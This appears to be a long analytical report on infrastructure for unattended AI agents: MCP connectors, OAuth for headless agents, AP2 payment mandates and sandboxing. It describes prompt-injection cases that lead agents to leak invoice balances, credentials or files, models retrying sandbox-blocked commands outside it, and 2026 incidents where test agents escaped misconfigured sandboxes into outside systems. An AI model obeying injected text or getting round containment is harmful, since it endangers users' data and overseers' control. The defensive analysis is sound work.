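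His method of estimating tool use from downloads also gives more weight to servers with many tools, because it counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If one person installs a browser server with 25 action tools and another installs a search server with one reading tool, action tools make up 96% of estimated use, even if the second person searches all day and the first never opens the browser. The totals also depend heavily on a few servers, with 13 accounting for 79.3% of downloads on NPM, one of the two package registries he used. The rise in action tools is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the 65% figure does not measure the share of agents' calls that change something.

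### Payments and other high-stakes actions

Stein estimated the stakes of each action tool from an O*NET survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money and reputation. He gave each tool the score of the occupation that its task belongs to. Most tools matched occupations with medium scores, such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with many more action tools than expected for a field with such a high score. Stein also found servers for managing medication, filing taxes and steering drones.

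An occupation's score can overstate the risk of a particular tool. The medical tools, for instance, generally processed images and could not authorise a prescription. The score can also understate the risk, since a tool that deletes files gets a medium score whether the files are on a test machine or are a hospital's only copy of its records.

The number of servers with payment tools rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein worked on these figures as part of a trial with British financial authorities, which were looking for early signs of agents making payments. The number of public tools of all kinds grew at a similar rate over the same period, rising about 36-fold from 4,888 to roughly 177,000. Even so, people who want an agent to spend money now have far more ways to arrange it, including cryptocurrency servers whose transfers nobody can reverse.

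### Who writes connectors, and the price of the next one

*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) examined 33,319 GitHub repositories related to MCP, after filtering out those with little sign of activity or interest. Of these, 93.7% used MCP to build something, while only 1.4% dealt mainly with its security or privacy. Outside general MCP tooling, many repositories follow a "build a server for X" pattern, in which the developer wraps one existing application. New repositories peaked at 4,026 in March 2026 and then fell, perhaps because recent projects have had less time to attract the stars or contributors needed to pass the filter.

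Of the 28,325 repositories that the researchers classified by use, 76% belonged to personal accounts and 24% to organisations. Some personal accounts belong to company employees, but an agent's owner who picks a server at random will probably depend on one person to maintain it in their spare time.

Coding agents increasingly help write the servers. Stein looked for traces of them in each project's first month, such as a note naming an AI co-author or a settings file for Claude Code. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code was the main tool in 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

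These traces do not show how much of the code a model wrote, and they miss developers who paste code from a chat window. Stein compared his method with a commercial detector of AI-written text on 197 repositories. The detector marked 85 introductory files as AI-generated, but his method had found traces in only 24 of those projects. Part of the rise may therefore come from developers moving from chat windows to coding agents that sign their work. If the method misses many cases, the true share in early 2026 was probably above 62%.

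The AutoMCP generator turns every operation in an API's specification into a tool. Mastouri and colleagues measured its success rates of 76% and 94.2% by running 2,190 tools from 77 APIs, telling Claude which tool to call and giving it valid inputs. The rates therefore measure whether the connectors work, not whether a model would choose the right tool.

Most failures came from errors that affected a whole API. All 151 Stripe tools tested and all 81 GitHub tools failed because the sign-in information in the specifications was missing or incorrect. After an automated repair, all of these tools worked. The repair program compares the specification with the company's documentation and asks a language model for a correction. Three of its 19 corrections were wrong, two of them because the documentation did not contain the real web address and the model filled in a made-up one.

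Choosing which operations to include was harder to automate. AutoMCP removed the kinds of operations that developers usually leave out and merged some of the rest, which reduced the median number of tools per API from 73 to 49. Its GitHub connector still had 789 tools, compared with 51 in the official one.

None of these studies measured how many hours or how much money it takes to build a connector. Suppose, using invented figures, that writing one by hand takes 30 hours at $80 an hour, or $2,400, and that a coding agent cuts this to three hours, or $240. A free connector then saves an agent's developer $240 instead of $2,400. K in the earlier formula is now so small that the number of agents sharing it hardly matters.

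Spending on assistants still helps an agent's developer even if nobody has shared a suitable server. Claude Code began as a tool for programmers who watch it work, and it now helps developers write connectors for any purpose.

Besides writing the code, somebody has to check that the connector works as described and fix it when the service changes its API. A user supervising the assistant notices when the invoice list comes back empty, but an unsupervised nightly job may proceed as if everyone has paid.

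### What is missing when nobody watches

Many connectors rely on the host to prevent mistakes, but many hosts do not prevent them either. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* covers 1,723 open-source hosts and reports that only 37.2% can hold a tool call until a person approves it. Far more support logging (90.8%) or let the user switch servers or tools on and off (77.2%). These figures weight every application equally, regardless of how many people use it.

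Even a good approval screen doesn't help when an agent works alone, so the connector or the service behind it would have to provide other protection, such as a way to undo actions. An email server could hold each message for ten minutes so that the owner or a checking program could cancel it. Stein mentions a coding agent that wiped a software company's live database in 2025, a mistake that would have mattered much less if the tool had first made a copy.

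A dry run lets a program check what a call would do before carrying it out. For example, if the reply is "This would email 43 customers" and the owner rarely has more than ten overdue invoices, a simple rule could stop the job. Drafts serve a similar purpose in Google's Gmail server.

Spending limits are harder to add to a bare wrapper, because it keeps no record of earlier calls. To cap refunds at $500 a day, the server needs a stored total for each account that updates correctly even when two requests arrive at once. The company that runs the payment service can do this better than an outside developer, who sees only the calls that pass through one connector.

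Unclear errors can cause repeated actions. If a request to email a reminder times out, the email may or may not have been sent. A person would check the sent folder, but an agent may just try again. If the nightly job sends 40 reminders, 1% of the calls time out after the message has gone, and the agent retries each of them, customers receive about 12 duplicate reminders a month. With refunds, the same fault would lose money. The usual remedy is to give each intended action a unique code, which the agent repeats when it retries so that the service can recognise the duplicate.

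Mastouri and colleagues' results suggest that few developers had added undo, dry runs or spending limits to their servers, though they did not count how many servers offer these features. In the 80 servers that were only bare wrappers, a user would generally get a dry run only if the underlying API already had one. Three of the seven more elaborate servers had extra controls that affect performance or safety, including rate limits on calls and filters that remove possible prompt injections from replies. A rate limit can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it does not prevent a single refund of $10,000.

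Some services protect their users from harmful tool calls, though often by bringing a person back into the process, as Stripe does for refunds and Supabase does for deletions.

In the costlier version of the earlier reminder example, the expected loss was $2 and the owner's check cost 25 cents. For undo and dry runs to replace that check without making the job more expensive, they would have to prevent seven-eighths of the loss, even if they cost nothing to run. A company whose customers approve every message has little reason to build safeguards that good, so the first customers who want to run the job unattended will probably have to pay for them.

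## Credentials: acting for a person and acting alone

An agent can use a connector only if the service behind it accepts a credential. Most of the servers that Mastouri and colleagues examined took a fixed key or something similar, which works at any hour but lets anyone who copies it do whatever the key allows. OAuth protects an account owner better because she can limit what an application may do and never gives it her password, but she has to be there to agree.

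### How delegated access works

MCP leaves authorisation optional. Some remote servers need none, such as context7, which Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) describes as serving only software documentation. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out an OAuth procedure for the rest. It involves the owner, the client, the MCP server and an authorisation server, which signs people in and issues tokens.

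| Step | What happens | Person at a browser? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client calls the MCP server without a token, and the server refuses and points to its sign-in details | No |
| 2 | The client finds the authorisation server and identifies itself | No |
| 3 | The client opens a browser page that names the MCP server and the permissions it wants | Yes |
| 4 | The owner signs in and consents | Yes |
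| 5 | The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code | Yes |
| 6 | The client exchanges the code for an access token and sometimes a refresh token | No |
| 7 | The client attaches the access token to every request until it expires | No |
| 8 | The client uses the refresh token, if it has one, to get a new access token | No |

The permissions are called scopes and have names such as "files:read". The access token carries the scopes that the owner agreed to.

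In step 3, the client also sends a scrambled form of a newly generated secret. It sends the secret itself in step 6, so someone who intercepts the code between those steps cannot use it without the secret. Every MCP server must also reject tokens issued for a different server, so a thief who steals the invoice application's calendar token cannot use it to open the billing account.

The owner has to be at a browser for three of the eight steps. She completes these steps when she first connects the service, and again if renewal fails or the application needs more permissions. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that companies have used OAuth for many years for background jobs, which run without the user present.

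### What breaks when the owner is away

Renewing credentials is the most obvious problem. The authorisation server may not issue a refresh token, and it can stop accepting one it has issued. In *Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP*, a talk for MCP developers, Ayesha (2026) shows several background agents failing within two minutes while their user is at lunch. The calendar agent cannot renew its token, the Slack agent needs a browser, and the email agent is waiting for approval.

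Stripe's 14-day limit means signing in about 26 times a year. If the nightly invoice job used five services with the same limit and each sign-in took two minutes, the owner would spend 260 minutes a year signing in. That time is worth $130 at the $30 an hour implied by the earlier reminder example. Forgetting to sign in could cost her more, since reminders would stop until she noticed.

Tokens can also remain valid after the task ends. If the invoice job takes four minutes and its access token lasts an hour, the token is usable for another 56 minutes, and a refresh token may last for weeks. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service. It recommends short-lived access tokens and requires applications that cannot keep a secret, such as those on a user's laptop, to get a new refresh token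 each time they use the old one.

Scopes tend to grow over time. Under MCP's rules, a client should start with the few scopes it needs and ask for more when a server refuses a call. The client then sends the owner back to the browser with a request that combines the old scopes and the new one, to keep the access it already had. If she allowed the application to delete files during a clean-up in March, it will probably still have that permission in October. An overnight agent can't send her to a browser, so its developer has a reason to ask for every scope on the first day.

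Service logs can be misleading too. Under an early version of the rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a person who completes the browser procedure gets a token "that identifies them personally". This is useful for an assistant. Microsoft, for example, lets tools reach other services under the user's identity, so the assistant has only that user's permissions (AI Central, *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production*). The alternative is often a service account, which belongs to a program and may have far more permissions. But if an agent uses its owner's token in an unattended run, the log lists her as the sender of an email she never saw. The token may also identify the application, but that doesn't distinguish the agent's actions from hers if she uses the same application herself.

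### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the computer company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place to save some output, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from more than one source and no way to determine which to use for a given request.

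Prompt injection can lead an agent into the same mistake. Suppose a customer replies to a reminder and hides in the reply a request for every other customer's unpaid balance. The nightly agent, which has permission to read all invoices and send email, collects the balances and sends them to him. The billing service and the email service each receive a valid token with the right scope, so every OAuth check passes. The customer has used the owner's authority to get information that the billing service would not have given him directly.

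The Model Context Protocol's security rules use the term for a related attack on servers that pass requests on to another company's service. An attacker uses a stolen code to get a token that the user never agreed to. If such a server uses one fixed identity for all its clients, the rules require it to get the user's consent separately for each newly registered client. This remedy also needs a person at a browser, and it would not have stopped the hidden text.

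Hardy's remedy was to have whoever makes a request supply the permission with it, so that the compiler could write only where its user could. In the invoice example, the agent would handle each customer's reply with a token that covered only that customer's account. OAuth scopes are usually much broader, such as "read invoices". In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol project listed two active working groups on narrower permissions, one on scopes for individual tools.

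### What MCP has added

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MCP, OAuth 2.1, PKCE, and the Future of AI Authorization* noted that an earlier version of MCP's rules did not settle how an autonomous program should prove its identity. The maintainers have since added several mechanisms, some of which help assistants and agents equally.

Client ID Metadata Documents simplify step 2. Under the older method, which the July 2026 revision deprecated, a client could register itself with each new authorisation server. Now its developer can publish a file describing the client on the web. The file's address identifies the client, and the authorisation server fetches the file to check it. This saves developers work but leaves the consent page in place. It also cannot by itself stop another program on the user's machine from posing as the client.

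Enterprise-managed authorisation moves the decision from the employee to the company. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the procedure:

1. The employee signs in to the AI application with her company account, and the application stores a token that proves who she is.
2. When it needs an MCP server, the application sends this token to the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins.
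3. The identity provider checks company policy and, if it allows the access, returns a signed grant.
4. The application exchanges the grant for an access token.

Only the first step needs a browser, so a nightly job should be able to repeat the later steps for as long as the identity provider accepts the stored token. Administrators can withdraw access in one place, and according to the documentation this takes effect immediately. However, an access token that has already been issued may work until it expires unless the MCP server checks whether access has been withdrawn.

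Client credentials let a program get authorisation without a user. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* recommends them for scheduled jobs and other unattended programs. The program signs a short statement with its private key, and the authorisation server checks the signature against a public key it already holds. In the documentation's sample code, the statement is valid for 300 seconds. A program can instead send a fixed secret, but anyone who steals the secret can pose as the program until its owner changes it.

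The resulting token represents the program, so logs can show the agent instead of the owner. The documentation advises developers to use the browser procedure when a user should explicitly authorise access. Reading the owner's mailbox is one such case, because the email company needs some evidence that she allowed this program to do so.

Token exchange would help with this. In an exchange, a client presents one token and receives another, which can be for a different service or have narrower permissions. The new token can name both the user and the program acting for her. Enterprise-managed authorisation already uses an exchange in its second and third steps, as Model Context Protocol's *CrossAppAccessProvider* shows. The maintainers want to use exchanges more widely, including when an agent passes part of a job to another agent, which should have less authority than the first.

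With workload identity, a cloud platform identifies each program it runs and gives it a short-lived digital credential that other services can verify. IETF's *Workload Identity* (2026), a draft from the main internet standards body, explains that this spares developers from storing secrets. Some companies already offer it, including Google Cloud, which ties an agent's access tokens to that agent's certificate so that a stolen token is useless elsewhere. A similar protection planned for MCP, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), requires the client to prove that it holds a particular private key.

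In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* listed workload identity and DPoP as ideas that the core maintainers were not actively working on. By August, a later roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) had made agent identity one of its five priorities, though it describes current thinking rather than firm commitments.

| Mechanism | Is a person needed? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Yes, to consent as before | In the July 2026 version and preferred |
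| Enterprise-managed authorisation | To sign in to the company account | Stable extension |
| Client credentials | Only to set it up | Stable extension |
| Token exchange | Not for the exchange itself | Used in enterprise-managed authorisation; wider use planned |
| Workload identity | Only to set it up | Planned; proposal still a draft in August 2026 |
| DPoP | No change | Planned; in conformance testing in July 2026 |
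| Human-presence attestation | Yes, since it would show that someone is there | Under discussion |

Both extensions are called stable, but they are off by default, and support varies between clients. Enterprise-managed authorisation also relies on a grant type that is still an IETF draft. *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026) advises agent developers to use client credentials until that draft is final.

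### Human-presence attestation

No stable or planned mechanism lets a service determine whether anyone is watching the agent. An email company might want to send a message at once if a user has just read it, but hold it for ten minutes if it came from a nightly job. The capabilities field in an MCP request cannot reliably distinguish these cases, because a headless program can also declare that it can ask a user questions, and the email company cannot check.

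The August roadmap mentions "human-presence attestation for distinguishing interactive clients from headless agents". An attestation is a signed statement that the recipient can verify. The maintainers list the idea separately from their planned work, among topics that may come into scope as a working group on agent identity forms. Model Context Protocol (2026) repeated the wording in a November edition. Neither edition describes how the attestation would work.

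The reliability of a signed claim that a person is present would depend largely on who signed it. The application can best detect whether someone is using it, but its developer would have an incentive to claim that someone is if services gave attended clients more freedom. The authorisation server is more independent but may only record when the owner last signed in. A fingerprint reader could show that someone touched the device at a particular moment, but the owner would have to touch it again whenever a service required fresh evidence.

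WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, explains that ordinary OAuth permissions cannot show that the user is still present. If someone gave an application permission to write files an hour ago, the permission still holds, but the person may have left the computer. MCP lets a server send the user to a web page partway through a call, and Model Context Protocol's *URL Mode Elicitation* gives the example of a GitHub sign-in. According to WorkOS, however, MCP has no agreed way to specify how recent the proof of presence must be. WorkOS recommends that for now developers build a separate approval tied to the user and the exact operation, roughly as Stripe does for refunds.

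Two other proposals resemble presence attestation but would not replace it, because the invoice agent could satisfy either while its owner was asleep. IETF's *ATA Protocol* (2026), an individual's draft, would verify that a credential tied to a person's device had authorised a channel, but explicitly does not determine whether a living person is there. IETF's *draft-brezun-human-continuity-http* would let a website recognise one human across all of that person's accounts, devices and agents.

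A simple division into attended and headless would also miss some useful cases. Ayesha describes a user who is away from the device running the agent but still reachable. That user could approve a refund by phone within a minute, while a sleeping owner could not. Even a user who is present may not be paying attention, and can approve forty messages without reading any of them.

If services adopted presence attestation, they could slow down, limit or refuse unattended calls, and an agent would gain less from connectors built for assistants. Some agents might benefit, though. A service that now bans automated use because it can't tell attended calls from unattended ones might let identified agents read data or prepare drafts.

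### What a buyer signs

Payment companies have had to deal with the same distinction. Online shops generally assume that a human presses the "buy" button, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* observed when Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). More than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, backed the protocol at launch. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out separate procedures for present and absent buyers.

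Both use mandates, which are signed records of what the buyer has authorised. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items. A payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them.

When the buyer is present, the merchant first signs a checkout listing the items and price. The agent prepares the checkout and payment mandates and ties them to that checkout with a code computed from the checkout's contents, so nobody can change the order unnoticed. It then passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. The buyer reads the details and signs. Her credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and releases the means of payment, and the merchant checks the checkout mandate before completing the sale.

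A buyer who will be absent uses the same kind of screen to sign "open" mandates before the agent has found anything to buy. These contain limits on the purchase, the agent's public key and normally an expiry time, which AP2 recommends keeping as short as the task allows. When the agent finds a suitable item, it prepares "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider receive both sets and check one against the other.

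| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer signs | The exact purchase and its payment | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
| When she signs | After the merchant has set the price | Before the agent has a purchase to propose |
| Who signs the final purchase | The buyer | The agent |
| What the merchant and wallet check | Her approval of this purchase | Her approval of the limits, the agent's signature, and whether the purchase is within the limits |

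Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* uses the terms from AP2's first version, in which the buyer signed a "cart mandate" if she was present and an "intent mandate" if she would be absent. It gives the example of someone who wants a new model of sneakers from a particular shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. The agent can buy the shoes at €240, but the merchant has to refuse the sale at €260, even if the agent has misread the price or a malicious web page has told it to ignore the limit.

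The limits protect the buyer only on the points she specifies. If she didn't give a size, an agent that buys the wrong one will pass every check. An agent might also try to make several purchases on one approval. To prevent this, AP2 forbids it to present further open mandates until it has received a rejection for the last attempt. But AP2 relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, while also treating that agent as a potential attacker. It would be safer for the credential provider to check for reuse itself.

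The buyer doesn't always sign with her own credential. AP2 lets merchants and payment companies accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers. They then rely on the provider to have shown her the purchase. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 doesn't cover how to resolve one. According to AP2, further standardisation will take place at FIDO, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

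### How much carries over

According to the AP2 specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the whole procedure when the buyer is present. The advance limits, the agent's own key and the comparison of open and closed mandates are there for purchases made in the buyer's absence, which suggests that the new work lies in supporting agents that act alone.

MCP has a similar division. An agent can use the assistant's tokens, scopes and authorisation servers unchanged, and five of the eight OAuth steps never needed a person. For unsupervised agents, developers have had to add ways to identify the agent itself, show that an absent user authorised it, and keep its authority narrow. Only the first has a widely settled solution, which is client credentials.

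The added parts are mostly older standards. OAuth has included client credentials since 2012, token exchange became a standard in 2020 and DPoP in 2023. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a draft co-written by staff of OpenAI and Okta, proposes securing agents with such standards and defines no new protocols. Tabata likewise sees no need for a fundamentally new model. Much of the access system for agents therefore comes from companies that wanted their servers to communicate with each other, and less of it from spending on AI assistants.

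How much an agent's owner saves depends on the infrastructure she already has. A large company that sets up enterprise-managed authorisation for its employees' assistants can probably use it for some overnight work at little extra cost. The small-business owner has no identity provider, so she must keep signing in or create long-lived keys. In the earlier formula, a key lowers A, the cost of access, but raises p, the chance of harm. Suppose keys save her the $130 a year she spends on signing in, and their theft could cost her $20,000. The keys are worthwhile only if they raise the yearly chance of such a theft by less than 0.65 percentage points.

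Short-lived machine identities would make that choice easier, but services have to accept them first. *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* proposes that MCP's move towards agent identity be judged a failure if, after two or three more versions, workload identity and DPoP are still drafts and most servers still rely on users' credentials. On the current release schedule, that point would come between September 2027 and March 2028.

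## Sandboxes for running agents' code

A credential limits what an outside service will do for an agent, but it doesn't limit the code the agent runs itself. If the invoice agent writes a short script to count the days since each due date, the script normally has the same access to the owner's laptop as any program she starts. It could read, upload or delete her tax returns and photographs. A sandbox removes most of that access before the script runs.

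### What a sandbox restricts

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is a typical example. It is off by default. According to Anthropic, once the user turns it on, the operating system applies the limits below to the shell commands the model runs.

| Resource | Default limit | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Only the project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | Most files in those folders |
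| Reading files | Very few limits | Nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords |
| Network | No address until the user or a setting allows it | Everything an approved address offers |
| Processes | Any program that a command starts has the same limits | Helper programs that Claude Code starts separately |
| Credentials | None until the user lists them | Any password or key the user forgot to list |

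A sandboxed command cannot connect directly to the internet. Its requests go to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them only if the address is on an approved list. By default, the proxy checks the name of the site but not the encrypted contents of the request. The user can also have the proxy hide a credential. The command then receives only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value when the request goes to an approved address.

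The limits on files and network depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send the user's private keys to an attacker, and an agent that could change any file could alter the system to gain network access. The sandbox also blocks changes to Claude Code's own settings files, even inside the project folder, because a command that could edit them might loosen the sandbox's limits for the next run.

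This sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore says the sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs, and recommends putting all of Claude Code inside a boundary.

### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

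Programs request access to files and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The simplest kind of sandbox adds rules to the user's ordinary kernel, which then blocks certain requests from certain programs. A container gives a program its own files and list of running processes, but usually still uses the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get through another barrier to reach the host. Small virtual machines built for short jobs are called microVMs.

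| Kind | Separate kernel | Delay at the start | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | No | Low | Minimal to low |
| Container | Usually not | Time to start a container | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | Yes | Time to boot an operating system | High |

The descriptions of delays come from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which gives no times in seconds, and the estimates of effort come from the company's guide to choosing a sandbox. Anthropic also runs virtual machines for its customers, which need no set-up beyond a Claude subscription and, for work on a GitHub repository, a linked GitHub account.

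Some of the software is free. Anthropic released the code for its operating-system sandbox as open source, and its guide points to a free program for running an agent in a microVM from Docker, a company that makes container software. An agent's owner who rents the machine pays for the time it runs. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents an hour, a nightly invoice job that takes four minutes would cost about $2.40 a year if the machine stopped after each run, and $876 if it ran continuously.

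### From the chat window to hosted machines

Anthropic has used all three kinds, choosing among them according to what each product could access. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude writes code and runs it in a container on Anthropic's servers, where files last only for the session. The user's own files are not there, so the code is unlikely to damage them but can't do much useful work on them either. Anthropic designed this sandbox mainly to protect its own servers, and its customers from one another.

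A coding assistant is more useful if it can work on the programmer's own files. Claude Code therefore ran on the user's machine, and it asked permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users soon began to approve these requests without much thought. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced the operating-system sandbox so that Claude Code could run commands within set limits without asking each time. This cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

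That figure measures interruptions, not accidents, and it comes from the company that built the sandbox. It still shows how work on assistants can unintentionally help unsupervised agents. Anthropic wanted to interrupt programmers less often, and an agent that needs fewer approvals can also do more on its own.

On the same day, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that runs each session in a hosted sandbox rather than on the programmer's computer. It chose a virtual machine on the user's computer for Claude Cowork, its desktop product for office workers, because it did not expect these users to judge whether a shell command was safe.

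The first version of Cowork ran everything inside the virtual machine, including the loop that sends requests to the model. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product did not work. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. It also moved out the local MCP servers, some of which needed databases and other programs on the host. Code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

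Automated approval followed, but it does not limit what an action can reach once it runs. Anthropic still tells users to isolate any run with permission prompts turned off entirely, and it recommends isolation as extra protection for unattended runs that use automated approval.

Other companies have reused Anthropic's sandbox program. GitLab, which makes software for storing and building code, runs its own agents inside it when they work on customers' build machines. Anthropic developed the program for programmers to use interactively, but it now provides part of GitLab's sandbox for server jobs.

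Much of the underlying technology is older than AI assistants. Anthropic's operating-system sandbox uses features already built into macOS and Linux, and its chat product relies on gVisor, a tool for isolating containers that engineers had tested against skilled attackers long before agents became common. Anthropic's own additions were mostly the proxies, the settings and the link to permission prompts. Anthropic reports that the standard parts held up across its products, while these additions had flaws. An agent developer who borrows an assistant's sandbox therefore gets both well-tested parts and much newer ones.

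### Installing a package and pushing code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. For example, Docker commands do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database tools cannot connect even to an approved address because they do not use the proxy. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access.

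When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to run it again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, a person sees the request and decides. In an unattended run, the outcome depends on a setting chosen beforehand. Anthropic has one mode that refuses the second attempt, which may leave the job unfinished. Another mode, with prompts switched off, allows it, so the model can bypass the sandbox whenever it blocks a command. Users can also forbid such attempts altogether.

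Suppose a programmer keeps the code for the invoice job on GitHub and wants each reminder to include a PDF of the invoice. She asks a coding agent to make the change overnight. The agent has to install a package (a bundle of someone else's code) that produces PDFs, test its work and push the result to GitHub, where she will read it the next day. The table covers the case where the package turns out to be malicious.

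| Step | In a closed sandbox | What she has to open | Risk that returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the package | Fails | The address of the package registry | The package's code can read any file that the sandbox leaves readable |
| Run the tests | Works | Nothing | The code runs again, but has few places to send what it finds |
| Connect to GitHub | Fails | GitHub's address | The code may be able to send her files to somebody else's repository |
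| Sign in and push | Fails | A GitHub token | If the code can read the token, it can use it on every repository the token covers |

She can reduce these risks by opening each route only as far as the job requires. In Claude Code's auto mode, a command can include its own list of addresses, and the automated check reviews both. If the check approves the list, the addresses are open only while that command runs. The agent could then reach the registry during the installation but not during the tests.

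Someone who already knows which package the agent will need can install it beforehand and keep the registry closed. GitLab's configuration file can list commands to run before the agent starts. Installing packages in advance works well for a job that repeats every night, but less well for open-ended work, where the agent may discover overnight that it needs something else.

In Claude Code's hosted version, the agent pushes code using a limited credential that works only with a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic says the proxy checks this credential and the details of the push, including whether it goes to the permitted branch (a separate line of changes), and only then adds the real GitHub token. A malicious package could still put bad code on that branch, but it could not read the token or push to the programmer's other repositories. She then has a good chance of catching the bad code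 in her morning review, before anyone uses it.

On her own Mac, she might undo this protection without noticing. Pushing to GitHub over SSH, a common method that uses a key file, fails inside the sandbox there even if she has approved the address. She can switch to another connection method, which needs its own credentials, or exempt git's network commands from the sandbox. Either fix gets the job running, but Anthropic notes that the exempted commands can reach any address.

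The GitHub proxy also shows why sandboxes don't get cheaper as quickly as connectors. An engineer had to decide what a legitimate push looks like and write a program to check for it. A service for sending invoices or changing a customer's address would need different checks. A company building assistants may pay for checks for the most popular services, but an agent that uses an obscure one will probably have to rely on a plain list of approved network addresses.

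### What a sandbox cannot prevent

A sandbox enforces its limits regardless of whether an action is sensible. A coding agent with permission to write in the project's folder can delete half the files there. Rules about folders can't block disastrous deletions while allowing useful ones, but the programmer can limit the damage by keeping another copy of the files.

A sandbox can block an attack without recognising it. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. Anthropic found that checks based on what the user wanted had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the address would have prevented the theft.

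Data can still leave through an approved address. Cowork has to communicate with Anthropic's service, so its virtual machine allowed traffic there. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to a stranger's account on that service. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credential. It now assumes that approving an address permits the use of everything the address offers.

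Permitted connectors create a similar problem, because the invoice agent's emails leave the sandbox. A stricter sandbox around its code would not help if the agent had picked the wrong customer. The owner could block the connector, but then the agent could not send any reminders.

The value of a sandbox therefore depends on how a job can go wrong. In the costlier version of the earlier reminder example, the expected loss of $2 came entirely from sending email to the wrong person, so even a perfect sandbox would not reduce it. The overnight coding job is risky because it runs a stranger's code next to the programmer's private files. A sandbox could remove much of that risk, although she would still have to read the code before using it.

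### Who checks the settings

Some agents run commands unprotected when their sandbox cannot start. Claude Code does this by default if the computer lacks the necessary software. GitLab's agents do it if the build machine cannot create a sandbox, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log. This may be tolerable when a person is present to notice the warning and refuse a dangerous command, but probably nobody will look at the log of a nightly run unless the job fails. Both products have a setting that stops the run if the sandbox cannot start. GitLab added its setting in version 19.6, well after the sandbox became generally available in version 18.8.

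AI companies had more serious containment failures in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's test agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

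In Anthropic's cases, the test environment had internet access because of a configuration mistake, and neither the company nor its testing partner knew. The earliest incidents occurred in April, and Anthropic found them in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,006 test runs. The incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The tests asked models to break into computers, and Anthropic had switched off some of its usual safeguards, so this rate would not apply to an invoice job. The delay is more relevant to ordinary users, because a setting had been wrong for about three months at a company with a professional security team, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either.

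Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration itself. The company now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to monitor runs as they happen. The company also reviewed recent internal tests and found other configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandbox.

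OpenAI had suitable monitoring software but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Some employees had seen warning signs in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand how serious those signs were.

Detecting a problem quickly may not be enough to stop an agent. ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*, an Israeli news report, describes a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during training. Monitoring software raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as expected, and there was confusion over whether to end the experiment. About two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI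 then halted training and testing of its most advanced models for 11 days.

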